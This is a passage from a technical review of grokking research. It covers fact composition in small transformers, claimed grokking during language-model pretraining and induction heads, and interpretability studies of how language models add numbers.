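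If the explanation for composition is right, an isolated fact should cause trouble only in the second step. Wang and colleagues' test couldn't show this because both facts in each question were isolated. Ye and colleagues tested the mixed cases:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used in two-step training | Used in two-step training | Succeeds after memorization |
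| Isolated | Used in two-step training | Succeeds later still |
| Used in two-step training | Isolated | Fails |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails |

In a more targeted experiment, they removed certain facts from the second step of all training questions but let them appear in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, while its performance on other questions was unaffected. This strongly supports the idea that the network needs separate access to a fact at each step.

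Success with an isolated first fact is less robust, appearing when 80 percent of the facts were used in two-step training but not at 50 or 30 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute this success to the isolated facts' bridge activations gradually becoming similar to those of the other facts. They regard it as a side effect of training on single facts rather than true composition.

An experimenter could have found the weak second step by measuring accuracy on the mixed questions, without examining the network's internals. But Wang and colleagues' two accuracy curves showed only that composition failed on isolated facts. The circuit explained why it failed and suggested how to repair it.

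### Sharing weights between layers

Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers of the network the same weights as the first four, so that the upper layers could use the facts stored in the lower ones. With this change, the network began to answer composition questions about isolated facts, though it learned to do so much more slowly than it learned new combinations of the other facts.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with a network that can run a block of four layers several times. With one pass, it failed completely on isolated facts. With two passes, it succeeded after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, never succeeded, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

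Kohli and colleagues also used patching and the logit lens, and their results suggest a different reason for the original failure. In their ordinary transformer, the bridge for an isolated fact could be read only from layer 7, too late for a second lookup. Wang and colleagues had found it at layer 5, as for other facts. Sharing weights could help in either case, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. But on mixed questions where the first fact was familiar and the second was isolated, the network still failed even though the bridge appeared in time. A late bridge may therefore add to the problem in some networks, but it can't be the whole cause.

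Shared weights don't make every stored fact usable, either. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared weights that had already learned composition. The networks could soon use a new fact as the first step of a question. When the second step required a new fact, they often found the right bridge entity but still failed to answer. One likely reason is that a network learns a single fact starting from the entity's own token, while the second lookup must start from an internal representation of that entity. Further training can teach the network to do this.

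### Accuracy without the expected circuit

The circuit can form without the delay. He, Zhang and colleagues added training questions that used each isolated fact in both the first and second reasoning steps. Their network then answered new questions through the bridge within 300,000 training steps, compared with more than a million for a network that grokked.

They also produced the reverse case. When the added questions used the isolated facts only in the second step, held-out accuracy still rose late, but they found no bridge in the intermediate layers with the logit lens. They call this "fake grokking". It still counts as grokking in the usual sense because the rise was delayed, but the network apparently didn't use the expected circuit. The logit lens is weak evidence for this because a network could use a bridge that the lens can't detect. The claim is more convincing because this network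 also memorized new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones, even in the first step.

Kohli and colleagues trained looped networks on chains of up to 40 facts, and some appeared to solve chains of 80. The researchers then used patching on a 60-step question, replacing its activations one at a time with those from another question. Only changes near the end of the chain had much effect on the answer. The network was inferring the answer from the last few relations without following the whole chain. It could do this because different starting points could lead to the same entity, after which their paths were identical.

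Kohli and colleagues then rebuilt the data so that no relation sent two entities to the same one, which keeps the paths separate. The ability to extrapolate shrank but didn't disappear. A network trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 facts and could solve chains of 24 when run for more passes.

Nobody has made comparable checks in the best-known attempt to apply grokking to real questions, *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025). Abramov and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based benchmark. The original data had only about one two-step question for every two facts. The team used language models to generate more questions and more facts, some of which were false. This raised the ratio to 8 questions per fact for comparison and 6.25 for composition.

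For the version of the data with short, structured facts, they report the best of three runs:

| Task | New combinations | Questions labelled out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% |

The contrast matches the one Wang and colleagues found, and the circuits they identified are a plausible explanation. Abramov and colleagues describe their own result as the formation of generalizing circuits, but they measured only accuracy and left analysis of the mechanism to future work. They also define out-of-distribution questions in two ways, once as questions about facts never used in training combinations and once as new combinations of entities and relations. Only the first definition matches Wang and colleagues' harder test.

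The comparison questions were also narrow. They asked whether two places were in the same country, and the 120 original facts covered places in just five countries. A network could score well by looking up both countries in parallel or by learning regularities in the place names. Patching one place's country into another question would help distinguish these possibilities.

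## Claims of grokking in language-model pretraining

The networks that learned invented facts saw the same examples repeatedly, and the experimenters knew exactly which questions they had held back. Neither is true when a laboratory pretrains a language model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Three research groups have nevertheless reported grokking, or something close to it, during pretraining. Each had to decide what counted as fitting the training data and what counted as generalizing, and the results depend heavily on those decisions.

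### Why the original definition does not carry over

For a small network, the delay is simple to measure. Song and Ye, for example, counted the epochs from when training accuracy first reached 99 percent to when held-out accuracy first reached 98 percent. This works because the training set is fixed, the held-out set comes from the same task, and the same measure applies to both.

Pretraining has no comparable point at which the model fits its training data, because it sees most of its text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) acknowledge in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that the loss on a passage can settle at a low value before the model trains on it. In a small network, a low loss on unseen examples would count as generalization.

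Language-model pretraining also has no natural held-out set. The model learns to predict text of every kind, and text very similar to a benchmark's grammar or arithmetic questions may appear anywhere in the training data.

Finally, training loss and benchmark scores measure different things. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice on a loss curve. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped learning arithmetic from its training text.

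### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters and publicly available checkpoints. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many separate networks, called experts. Li and colleagues measured the model's loss at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, using 10,000 pretraining passages from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning and organic chemistry.

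They count passage i as memorized from step $t_i^*$ if its loss is low from then on and stays close to its value at the final checkpoint T:

$$\ell_i(\theta_t)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell_i(\theta_t)-\ell_i(\theta_T)|\le\delta \quad\text{for all } t\ge t_i^*$$

They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25 percent of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint. In a robustness check on the chemistry passages, they varied ε from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent, so it would have about two chances in a billion of reproducing a ten-token passage. The criterion selects passages that the model predicts fairly well and has stopped improving on, a much weaker standard than memorization in a network that answers every training sum correctly.

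Raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned each one on instruction data for three epochs before testing it. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights. They also discarded the 10 percent of test items that the model seemed most likely to have seen in pretraining.

In every domain, benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after many passages had met the criterion. Mathematics and code required far more such passages than the other two domains. Passages met the criterion at very different times, so Li and colleagues conclude that the model shows no global grokking, in which most of the data are memorized together and most test answers improve together later. They looked instead for "local" grokking in matched groups of data.

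To form the groups, they sorted training passages by the step at which each counted as memorized, and test items by the step from which the model answered them consistently, with at most one error at later checkpoints. An algorithm then paired each training group with a test group to maximize the total similarity of their sentence embeddings. In the four pairs they show, all from mathematics, test accuracy jumps some time after the training loss levels off.

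### What the grouping guarantees

Much of this pattern follows from how the groups were made. Suppose a model's benchmark accuracy rises in a straight line over ten checkpoints, with the same number of items becoming reliably correct at each one. If we group the items by the checkpoint at which they became reliable, each group's accuracy will jump at that checkpoint, even though overall accuracy rises steadily. The selection also guarantees a flat training loss, because each training group contains only passages whose loss had stopped changing.

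The sorting leaves open which of the two events comes first. The choice of groups matters here because Li and colleagues concentrated on passages memorized early, which leave more checkpoints to observe afterward. If a training group settles at the second checkpoint and its partner is equally likely to be any of ten test groups, the partner will settle later eight times in ten. Matching by similarity may improve on chance, but all the groups in a domain draw on the same sources, and the algorithm must give every group a partner even if the differences in similarity are slight. Rematching the groups at random within each domain would show how much of the delay depends on the pairing.

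Groups that were memorized later reportedly also had a longer delay before their test items improved, even though fewer checkpoints remained after memorization. This pattern doesn't follow from the method and could reflect a real difference in difficulty, but the evidence is only four pairs.

### Routing pathways

Li and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model while the loss was flat. For each passage, they listed the most heavily used experts in every layer, up to 70 percent of the routing weight, and joined the lists into a "pathway". Their first measure, pathway distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one passage's pathway into another's. The second, pathway consistency, compares the experts that a single passage uses in neighboring layers. Each expert has a vector in the router's weights, and the measure takes the cosine similarity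 between the weighted average of these vectors in one layer and in the next. (As printed, the formula subtracts this similarity from 1, so lower values mean smoother routing, but the results treat higher values as smoother.)

At first, most passages took nearly the same route through the experts. Their pathways then diverged. After a group had met the memorization criterion, the distances between its pathways shrank again, most in the early layers, but grew in the last layer. The distances between mathematics and code pathways did not decline steadily, which is evidence against a general drift in routing that affects all text equally. How evenly the model spread its tokens over the experts explained only about 6 percent of the variation in distance.

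Across checkpoints, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance, depending on the domain, and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. Training loss correlated much more weakly with accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore propose using pathway distance and consistency to monitor generalization, which takes almost no extra compute and doesn't require tuning or testing the model.

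These correlations are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues calculated them only from the point where accuracy began its sustained rise, which leaves few checkpoints. Several of the reported rank correlations are exactly 0.9487 or 0.9747, the values that four or five points in perfect order would give if two of them were tied. Any two quantities that move steadily in one direction are also strongly correlated. For example, if accuracy rises at every checkpoint, it has a perfect rank correlation with the number of training steps. A better test would be to predict the accuracy of a different model, or of the same model at a checkpoint where accuracy fell.

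The accompanying theorem bounds the error of a one-layer model whose router is fixed and whose experts stay close to their initial weights. It doesn't cover the observed case, in which the router changes throughout pretraining.

More importantly for a claim about mechanism, the pathways show which experts process a passage but not what those experts compute. Two passages might take similar routes because the model applies the same rule to both, or because they share vocabulary. Like the other measures that don't depend on a known circuit, pathway distance can indicate that something inside the model has changed but can't identify what changed.

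### Grammar in phrases the model has and hasn't seen

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, make two objections to the OLMoE study. Li and colleagues tuned the checkpoints before testing them, so it is unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining alone. They also defined grokking by training loss, without a validation split. The first objection is strongest for mathematics, because the tuning data were mathematics problems and could have taught the model more than how to follow instructions. Li and colleagues repeated the commonsense test with larger LoRA matrices and got nearly the same correlations, but this doesn't show what the checkpoints could do without tuning.

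Muckatira and colleagues avoided tuning by testing grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The test only checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

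As a substitute for training and validation sets, they split the pairs into two groups using the key phrase in each pair, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either version occurred word for word in the text used for those 2,000 steps, and as unexposed otherwise. The lag is the number of steps between the model reaching 80 percent accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching it on the unexposed pairs.

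BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs, each testing one grammatical pattern. Muckatira and colleagues excluded sets that the models learned almost at once or never learned well, that lacked a suitable key phrase, or that had too few exposed pairs. They also required the unexposed pairs to reach 80 percent eventually. This left six sets, and none of the filters required the exposed pairs to improve first.

As a control, they randomly split the pairs in each set into two groups of the original sizes 1,000 times and counted how often the lag was at least as long as the observed one. The table gives the results for three training runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

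| Grammatical pattern | Lag in steps, by run | Runs with p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300, 900, not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" with verbs such as "seem" | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

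Five of the six sets had significant lags in at least two runs. The split should understate the difference between the groups, because it counts a phrase that first occurred at step 1,900 as exposed even at step 500.

The lag is real, but its cause is uncertain. The random splits preserve only the group sizes, so they rule out a lag that arises from arbitrarily dividing the phrases into groups of those sizes. They don't rule out a lag caused by other differences between phrases that occur in web text and phrases that don't. For example, the words in exposed phrases are probably more common. To choose between "this sketch" and "this sketches", a model has to have learned that "this" takes a singular noun and that "sketch" is singular. It will learn the second fact sooner for nouns that appear often in its training data. A model that had the rule from the start and never memorized a phrase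 could therefore do well on the exposed pairs first.

Muckatira and colleagues cite Ruzzetti and colleagues' finding that word frequency has only a small effect on grammatical tasks. But that finding concerns fully trained models, and frequency should matter most early in training, when rare words have occurred only a few times. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases made of equally common words would help. A better test would be to delete a random half of the key phrases from the training text and train again, so that chance alone determines which phrases the model sees. This would take little compute because the models are small and the runs are short.

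Difficulty could also matter within a single pattern. Longer phrases are less likely to occur word for word, so unexposed phrases may be longer or have more words between the subject and its verb.

Even if exposure causes the lag, the result differs substantially from the grokking that Power and colleagues found. The training loss was still falling steeply, from 4.91 at step 600 to 4.00 at step 2,000, so the model had not fitted its training text when the unexposed pairs improved. Muckatira and colleagues call their lag between checkpoints an analogue and contrast it with the long gap in the original experiments.

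They also report that in one attention head, the average attention from the noun to its determiner rose by 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between step 100 and the point where the unexposed pairs reached 80 percent. Different heads changed most for different grammatical patterns. These changes suggest where to look for a circuit, but the researchers picked this head because it had the largest increase of the 64 heads, and they didn't ablate it.

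They also found that the model needed far fewer bits to encode the grammatical key phrases by the end of the lag, and that this number changed little afterward. They take this as a sign that the model was learning the grammatical pattern. But the loss on all text followed a similar course, falling by 2.68 between steps 100 and 600 and by only 0.91 over the next 1,400 steps.

### Known circuits followed through pretraining

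Researchers have followed at least one identified circuit through the pretraining of language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads in 34 transformers during training. An induction head continues a sequence such as "A B … A" with B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B records that A came before it. When A occurs again, the induction head uses that record to attend to B and raises B's probability.

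In models with more than one layer, these heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference between the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The change was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve. It also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", models from later in training wrongly predicted "Dursley" again at the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

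Two interventions support a causal link. One-layer transformers can't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key, the vector that determines which positions attend to it, with the key of the token before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

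Here σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability too, and deeper models gained it earlier. The other intervention was to ablate the induction heads, which eliminated almost all of the benefit from context in small models without MLPs.

For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints. They point out that some other development, such as the model learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. They also note that a constant score after the transition doesn't mean the mechanism stayed the same.

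This was a phase change and not grokking, since the model did not first go through a period of fitting the training text without generalizing, but it shows what tracking a circuit in pretraining involves. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar change under more controlled conditions, in small transformers that had to pick the right label from their context. The networks first learned to choose at random between the two labels present, then improved suddenly as induction heads formed. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while keeping what they supplied to the second layer, lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent, so the answers came through the induction heads in the second layer.

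### Copying as a form of grokking

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) connect these heads to grokking. They trained a transformer with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they gave it 50 sequences of random tokens, repeated the beginning of one of them and checked whether the model completed it correctly. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

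Lv and colleagues respond to a question, apparently from reviewers, about whether a flat training loss shows that the model has fitted its data. They agree that training loss is a poor guide, since it can keep falling as other abilities improve. Instead they use the score of Olsson and colleagues, which stabilized after about 1.85 billion tokens, as evidence that copying within the training text had reached its limit long before test accuracy rose.

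That is a better comparison, but the two tests differ in more than whether the examples are new. Meaning and grammar also help the model predict a repeated phrase in ordinary text, while in a random sequence it can use only the earlier occurrence. The late surge could show that a weak copying mechanism became strong enough to work without those clues. There may have been no memorizing solution for it to replace.

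Lv and colleagues offer further parallels with grokking. When they halved or doubled the amount of text in each update, copying still appeared after about 38,000 updates, so its timing depended on the number of updates rather than the number of tokens. They compare this to Wang and colleagues' finding that the amount of data doesn't affect the speed of grokking. However, Wang and colleagues varied the number of distinct facts, which the network saw repeatedly. Dropout brought the surge forward to 10 billion tokens, and both dropout and weight decay raised the final accuracy. These effects are compatible with grokking, but regularization can also improve ordinary learning.

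Lv and colleagues also scored every head at each checkpoint for how closely it behaved like an ideal induction head. Strong induction heads appeared first in the shallower layers and later in deeper ones. This is the most direct evidence in any of the three studies that a known type of component developed during the delay, but without ablations it is only correlational. If Olsson and colleagues' scores are a guide, the first induction heads were already working at about 2 billion tokens, and it isn't clear what was still missing at 10 billion.

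A model that copies well doesn't necessarily rely on many induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and an added component for copying. These models copied repeated random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size, but had only 4 induction heads at a sequence length of 128, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

Copying might also appear late for a reason unrelated to memorization. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple that time.

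### The case for requiring mechanistic evidence

A lag between two curves can have many causes, and it appears even in models as simple as Gning and Dohmatob's, which have no circuit to replace. In pretraining, word frequency, context length and answer format can also cause a lag. A lag therefore can't establish that a general rule displaced memorization in a language model. Showing that would require finding the rule's circuit, following it across checkpoints and removing it.

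Finding the circuit shows that the model's improvement isn't a collection of unrelated changes. Tracking the circuit through training shows that it wasn't there all along, and removing it shows that the model uses it. A model can represent something without using it, as Ye and colleagues' networks did with the bridge entity before they generalized.

| Case | Circuit found | Followed in training | Removed or replaced |
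| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented facts, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, by patching |
| Use of context in small models, Olsson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of context in their largest models | Heads identified by behavior | About 15 checkpoints | No |
| Copying, Lv and colleagues | Heads identified by score | Yes | No |
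| Grammar, Muckatira and colleagues | Candidate heads | Yes | No |
| OLMoE, Li and colleagues | No | Routing only | No |

The missing test would be easy to run on the grammar models. An experimenter could disable the heads that connect a noun to its determiner at a checkpoint where the exposed pairs have reached 80 percent and the unexposed pairs haven't. If the model has only stored phrases such as "this sketch", its answers on exposed pairs should mostly survive, provided that the stored phrases don't depend on the same heads. Disabling the heads at a later checkpoint should damage answers on both groups. If it already damages answers on exposed pairs at the early checkpoint, the model was probably using the rule by then, and the lag reflects something else, such as unfamiliar words.

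The best support for this demand comes from the "fake grokking" of He, Zhang and colleagues, in which accuracy rose late but the network didn't produce the expected bridge and couldn't combine new facts with old ones. In their ordinary run, the network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to produce the right bridge for held-out questions, but it didn't reliably turn the bridge into an answer until after a million. The two runs had similar accuracy curves, although the networks had different abilities. He, Zhang and colleagues caution that they tried only a few ways of adding training questions and only networks that share weights between layers, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

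### When the lag may be enough

Someone training a language model may not care which circuit is responsible. Muckatira and colleagues suggest using the lag to decide when to change the mixture of training data, since laboratories increasingly pretrain in stages. If accuracy on unexposed grammar has levelled off, more of the same text will probably improve it little, whatever the mechanism. A monitor like pathway distance would also be useful if it predicted benchmark scores in new models, even if nobody could explain why it did.

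Fake grokking can also be used to argue against the demand for a circuit. An experimenter could have discovered the network's failure to combine new facts by teaching it some and asking questions about them, so a wider set of behavioral tests can sometimes substitute for identifying a circuit.

These replies are right about decisions that depend only on when performance improves, but they don't show that a rule replaced memorization. Behavioral tests can make that claim more or less likely, but the tester has to think of the right questions beforehand, and those questions often come from knowing the circuit.

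Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Researchers who claim grokking in pretraining can meet that standard without finding a full circuit if they state which result would refute the claim. Muckatira and colleagues came close, since their random splits could have produced the same lags and did so for one set of pairs. It is harder to say what would have counted as a negative result for the matched groups in OLMoE, because each test group was certain to show a leap.

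### More training instead of more text

The difference matters for a proposal that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. High-quality text is becoming scarce, and grokking raises the hope that much longer training could bring generalization without more data. If language models work like the modular-addition networks, a laboratory could keep training on the text it has until general rules replace memorized passages.

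Results from small networks are only partly encouraging, because further training favors memorization when the training set is below the critical size that Varma and colleagues described. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) likewise reports that networks trained from scratch on too little data fail to generalize. They did generalize when they learned from the outputs of a network that had already grokked a related task, but training that other network requires enough data. Nobody knows the critical size for grammar, arithmetic or chemistry in a collection of web text, or whether each has a single threshold.

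The pretraining studies don't settle the matter, because their models kept receiving mostly new text. When OLMoE's benchmark scores rose late, the model had trained on far more text than at the earlier checkpoints, so the rise isn't evidence that repeating the earlier text would have had the same effect. Lv and colleagues' finding that copying depends on the number of updates is more favorable, since a model given half as much text per update learned to copy after half as much text in total. But copying is an unusually general skill that a model can learn from almost any text, and their experiment reduced the amount of text without repeating it.

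He, Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off between training time and the number of training questions that combine facts. Long training may be necessary when there are few such questions, but with enough of them a model can stop training as soon as it has fitted its data and do equally well. A laboratory short of text can then pay either for more passes over the same data or for new or generated data that exercise the missing skill.

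Whether to repeat the same text or add fresh text depends on the cause of the delay. If weight decay is slowly shifting the model from stored answers to a rule, extra passes could complete the shift. If the model lacks experience with rare words, extra passes would only show it the same few sentences containing them. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by training copies of a model on a fixed body of text, repeating it many times for some copies and adding fresh text for others. Ablating the relevant heads at intervals would show which answers depend on them.

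## How language models add numbers

Addition is the most direct test of whether the circuits found in small networks reappear in models trained on text. Researchers know in detail how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113, so they can ask a language model for a sum and look for the same parts. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around as modular addition does, so 60 + 60 has to give 120, not 7. But the inputs are similar, because most of the language models in these studies have a separate token for every whole number up to some limit (361 in GPT-J, 999 in Llama 3). They receive 36 as a single symbol, much as the small networks did.

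### Waves in number representations

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for sine waves in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it on arithmetic. For problems such as 15 + 93, they decomposed what each late layer added to the scores of the possible answers into waves. The MLPs contributed slow waves, which raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Both the MLPs and the attention layers contributed fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 can't distinguish 98, 108 and 118, but it separates 108 from 107 and 109, so the slow waves don't have to peak exactly at the answer.

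Waves in a model's number embeddings are not enough to show that a linear classifier can read a number's last digit from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word-embedding methods, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then tested whether a linear classifier could read the last digit from the embeddings. The classifier was right about 87 percent of the time for a transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10.

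This can happen, for example, when the numbers 0 to 999 lie on a line, each at its last digit plus 100 times its number of full tens. Then 7 is at 7, 17 is at 107 and 27 is at 207. Numbers ending in 9 are slightly farther right on average than numbers ending in 0, and such differences in average position between last digits produce a spike at period 10. But a linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten stretches, and all ten last digits recur throughout the line, so the classifier cannot reliably identify the last digit.

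When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number appeared overall, the spikes remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The spikes therefore require only that some numbers are more common than others. To make the last digit readable, the transformer had to learn from the contexts in which numbers occur. Fu and colleagues include Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from spectra, but Nanda and colleagues also removed the waves from their network's logits and measured how much worse it performed, and a claim about a language model needs similar evidence.

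### A helix in GPT-J

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 percent. Most of their detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, which has the simplest MLPs of the three.

They propose that the model represents a number a by nine quantities, namely a itself and a cosine and sine at each of four periods:

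$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^{\top}\quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here $h_a$ is the activation at the token for $a$, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole representation a generalized helix.

To test the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21 and the real activation for a raised it by 8.34, so the helix's nine quantities preserved about 86 percent of the effect. Nine principal components of the activations raised it by only 6.13, and a polynomial in a by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result isn't explained by nine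 adjustable quantities being able to fit anything.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the computation in GPT-J then takes three more steps. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b. MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answers. About 1 percent of the neurons (4,587) were enough for the model to complete 80 percent of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

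Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but their evidence doesn't establish that the models use it. The Pizza algorithm would also produce waves of a + b, and they acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that combines a with b. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b also had less causal effect than in the other two models.

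### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons in some of the same models and described a much less orderly mechanism. They studied all four arithmetic operations, mainly in Llama-3-8B, with operands and results up to 1,000. By patching components one at a time, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. This circuit preserved 96 percent of the model's behavior, measured by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late MLPs were enough to get the answers right.

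Many of these neurons followed simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron fired because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to an even first operand, a particular digit pattern or two equal operands. Each relevant neuron raised the score of 158 slightly, and together they made its score the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model neither memorizes sums nor follows a robust algorithm.

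Of the most important neurons, 91 percent matched at least one rule. The standard for a match was loose, requiring slightly more than 60 percent overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted the rule. The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and lowered it less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy didn't collapse.

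On average, problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, so the errors weren't due to a lack of applicable rules. But those neurons together boosted the right answer slightly less.

### Rough size and last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that computes its last digit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarizes this separation as coarse and fine-grained processing.

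For 36 + 59, the last-digit path uses only 6 and 9, which add up to 15, so the answer ends in 5. If the rough path places the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so the rough path can be off by several units without causing an error. But it must include the carry, because adding only the tens gives 80, and a range centered there would lead to 85 or 75. In GPT-2-XL, the slow waves similarly approximate the sum, while the fast waves determine its last digit.

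The evidence for the two paths comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside a model influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. The graph describes a substitute model that researchers build to imitate the original with parts that are easier to interpret. A path in the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by intervening on that model.

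### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. The model places the 12 months on a circle, but it doesn't get the answer by rotating around that circle, the way the small networks did with their modulus.

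They located the steps of the addition with distributed alignment search. This method trains a projection onto a few directions in the model's activations, so that swapping the activations along those directions between two prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. For months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, the model combined the inputs in the MLP of layer 18 at the last token. The circular representation of the months appeared at that token only from about layer 22, too late to have been used for the addition.

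Feucht and colleagues then copied activations between tasks. An activation from "6 + 8 =" made a prompt about months produce February, about as reliably as the model usually answers such questions. In the other direction, an activation from "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. Copying in this direction worked in over 60 percent of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct. They had trained each projection on a single task, so the training did not make the tasks share a format.

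The answers that were 100 too high are consistent with the model using waves. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100, so the waves for 14 and 114 are identical. Something else has to represent the hundreds. The researchers suggest that the model never fills in the hundreds place for questions about months because the sums are always small.

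The model also sometimes added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. It often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. For the months questions it got wrong, copying its activation into an addition prompt produced the right total 63 percent of the time. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that such cases are typical of language models, in which competing signals can override a sound procedure.

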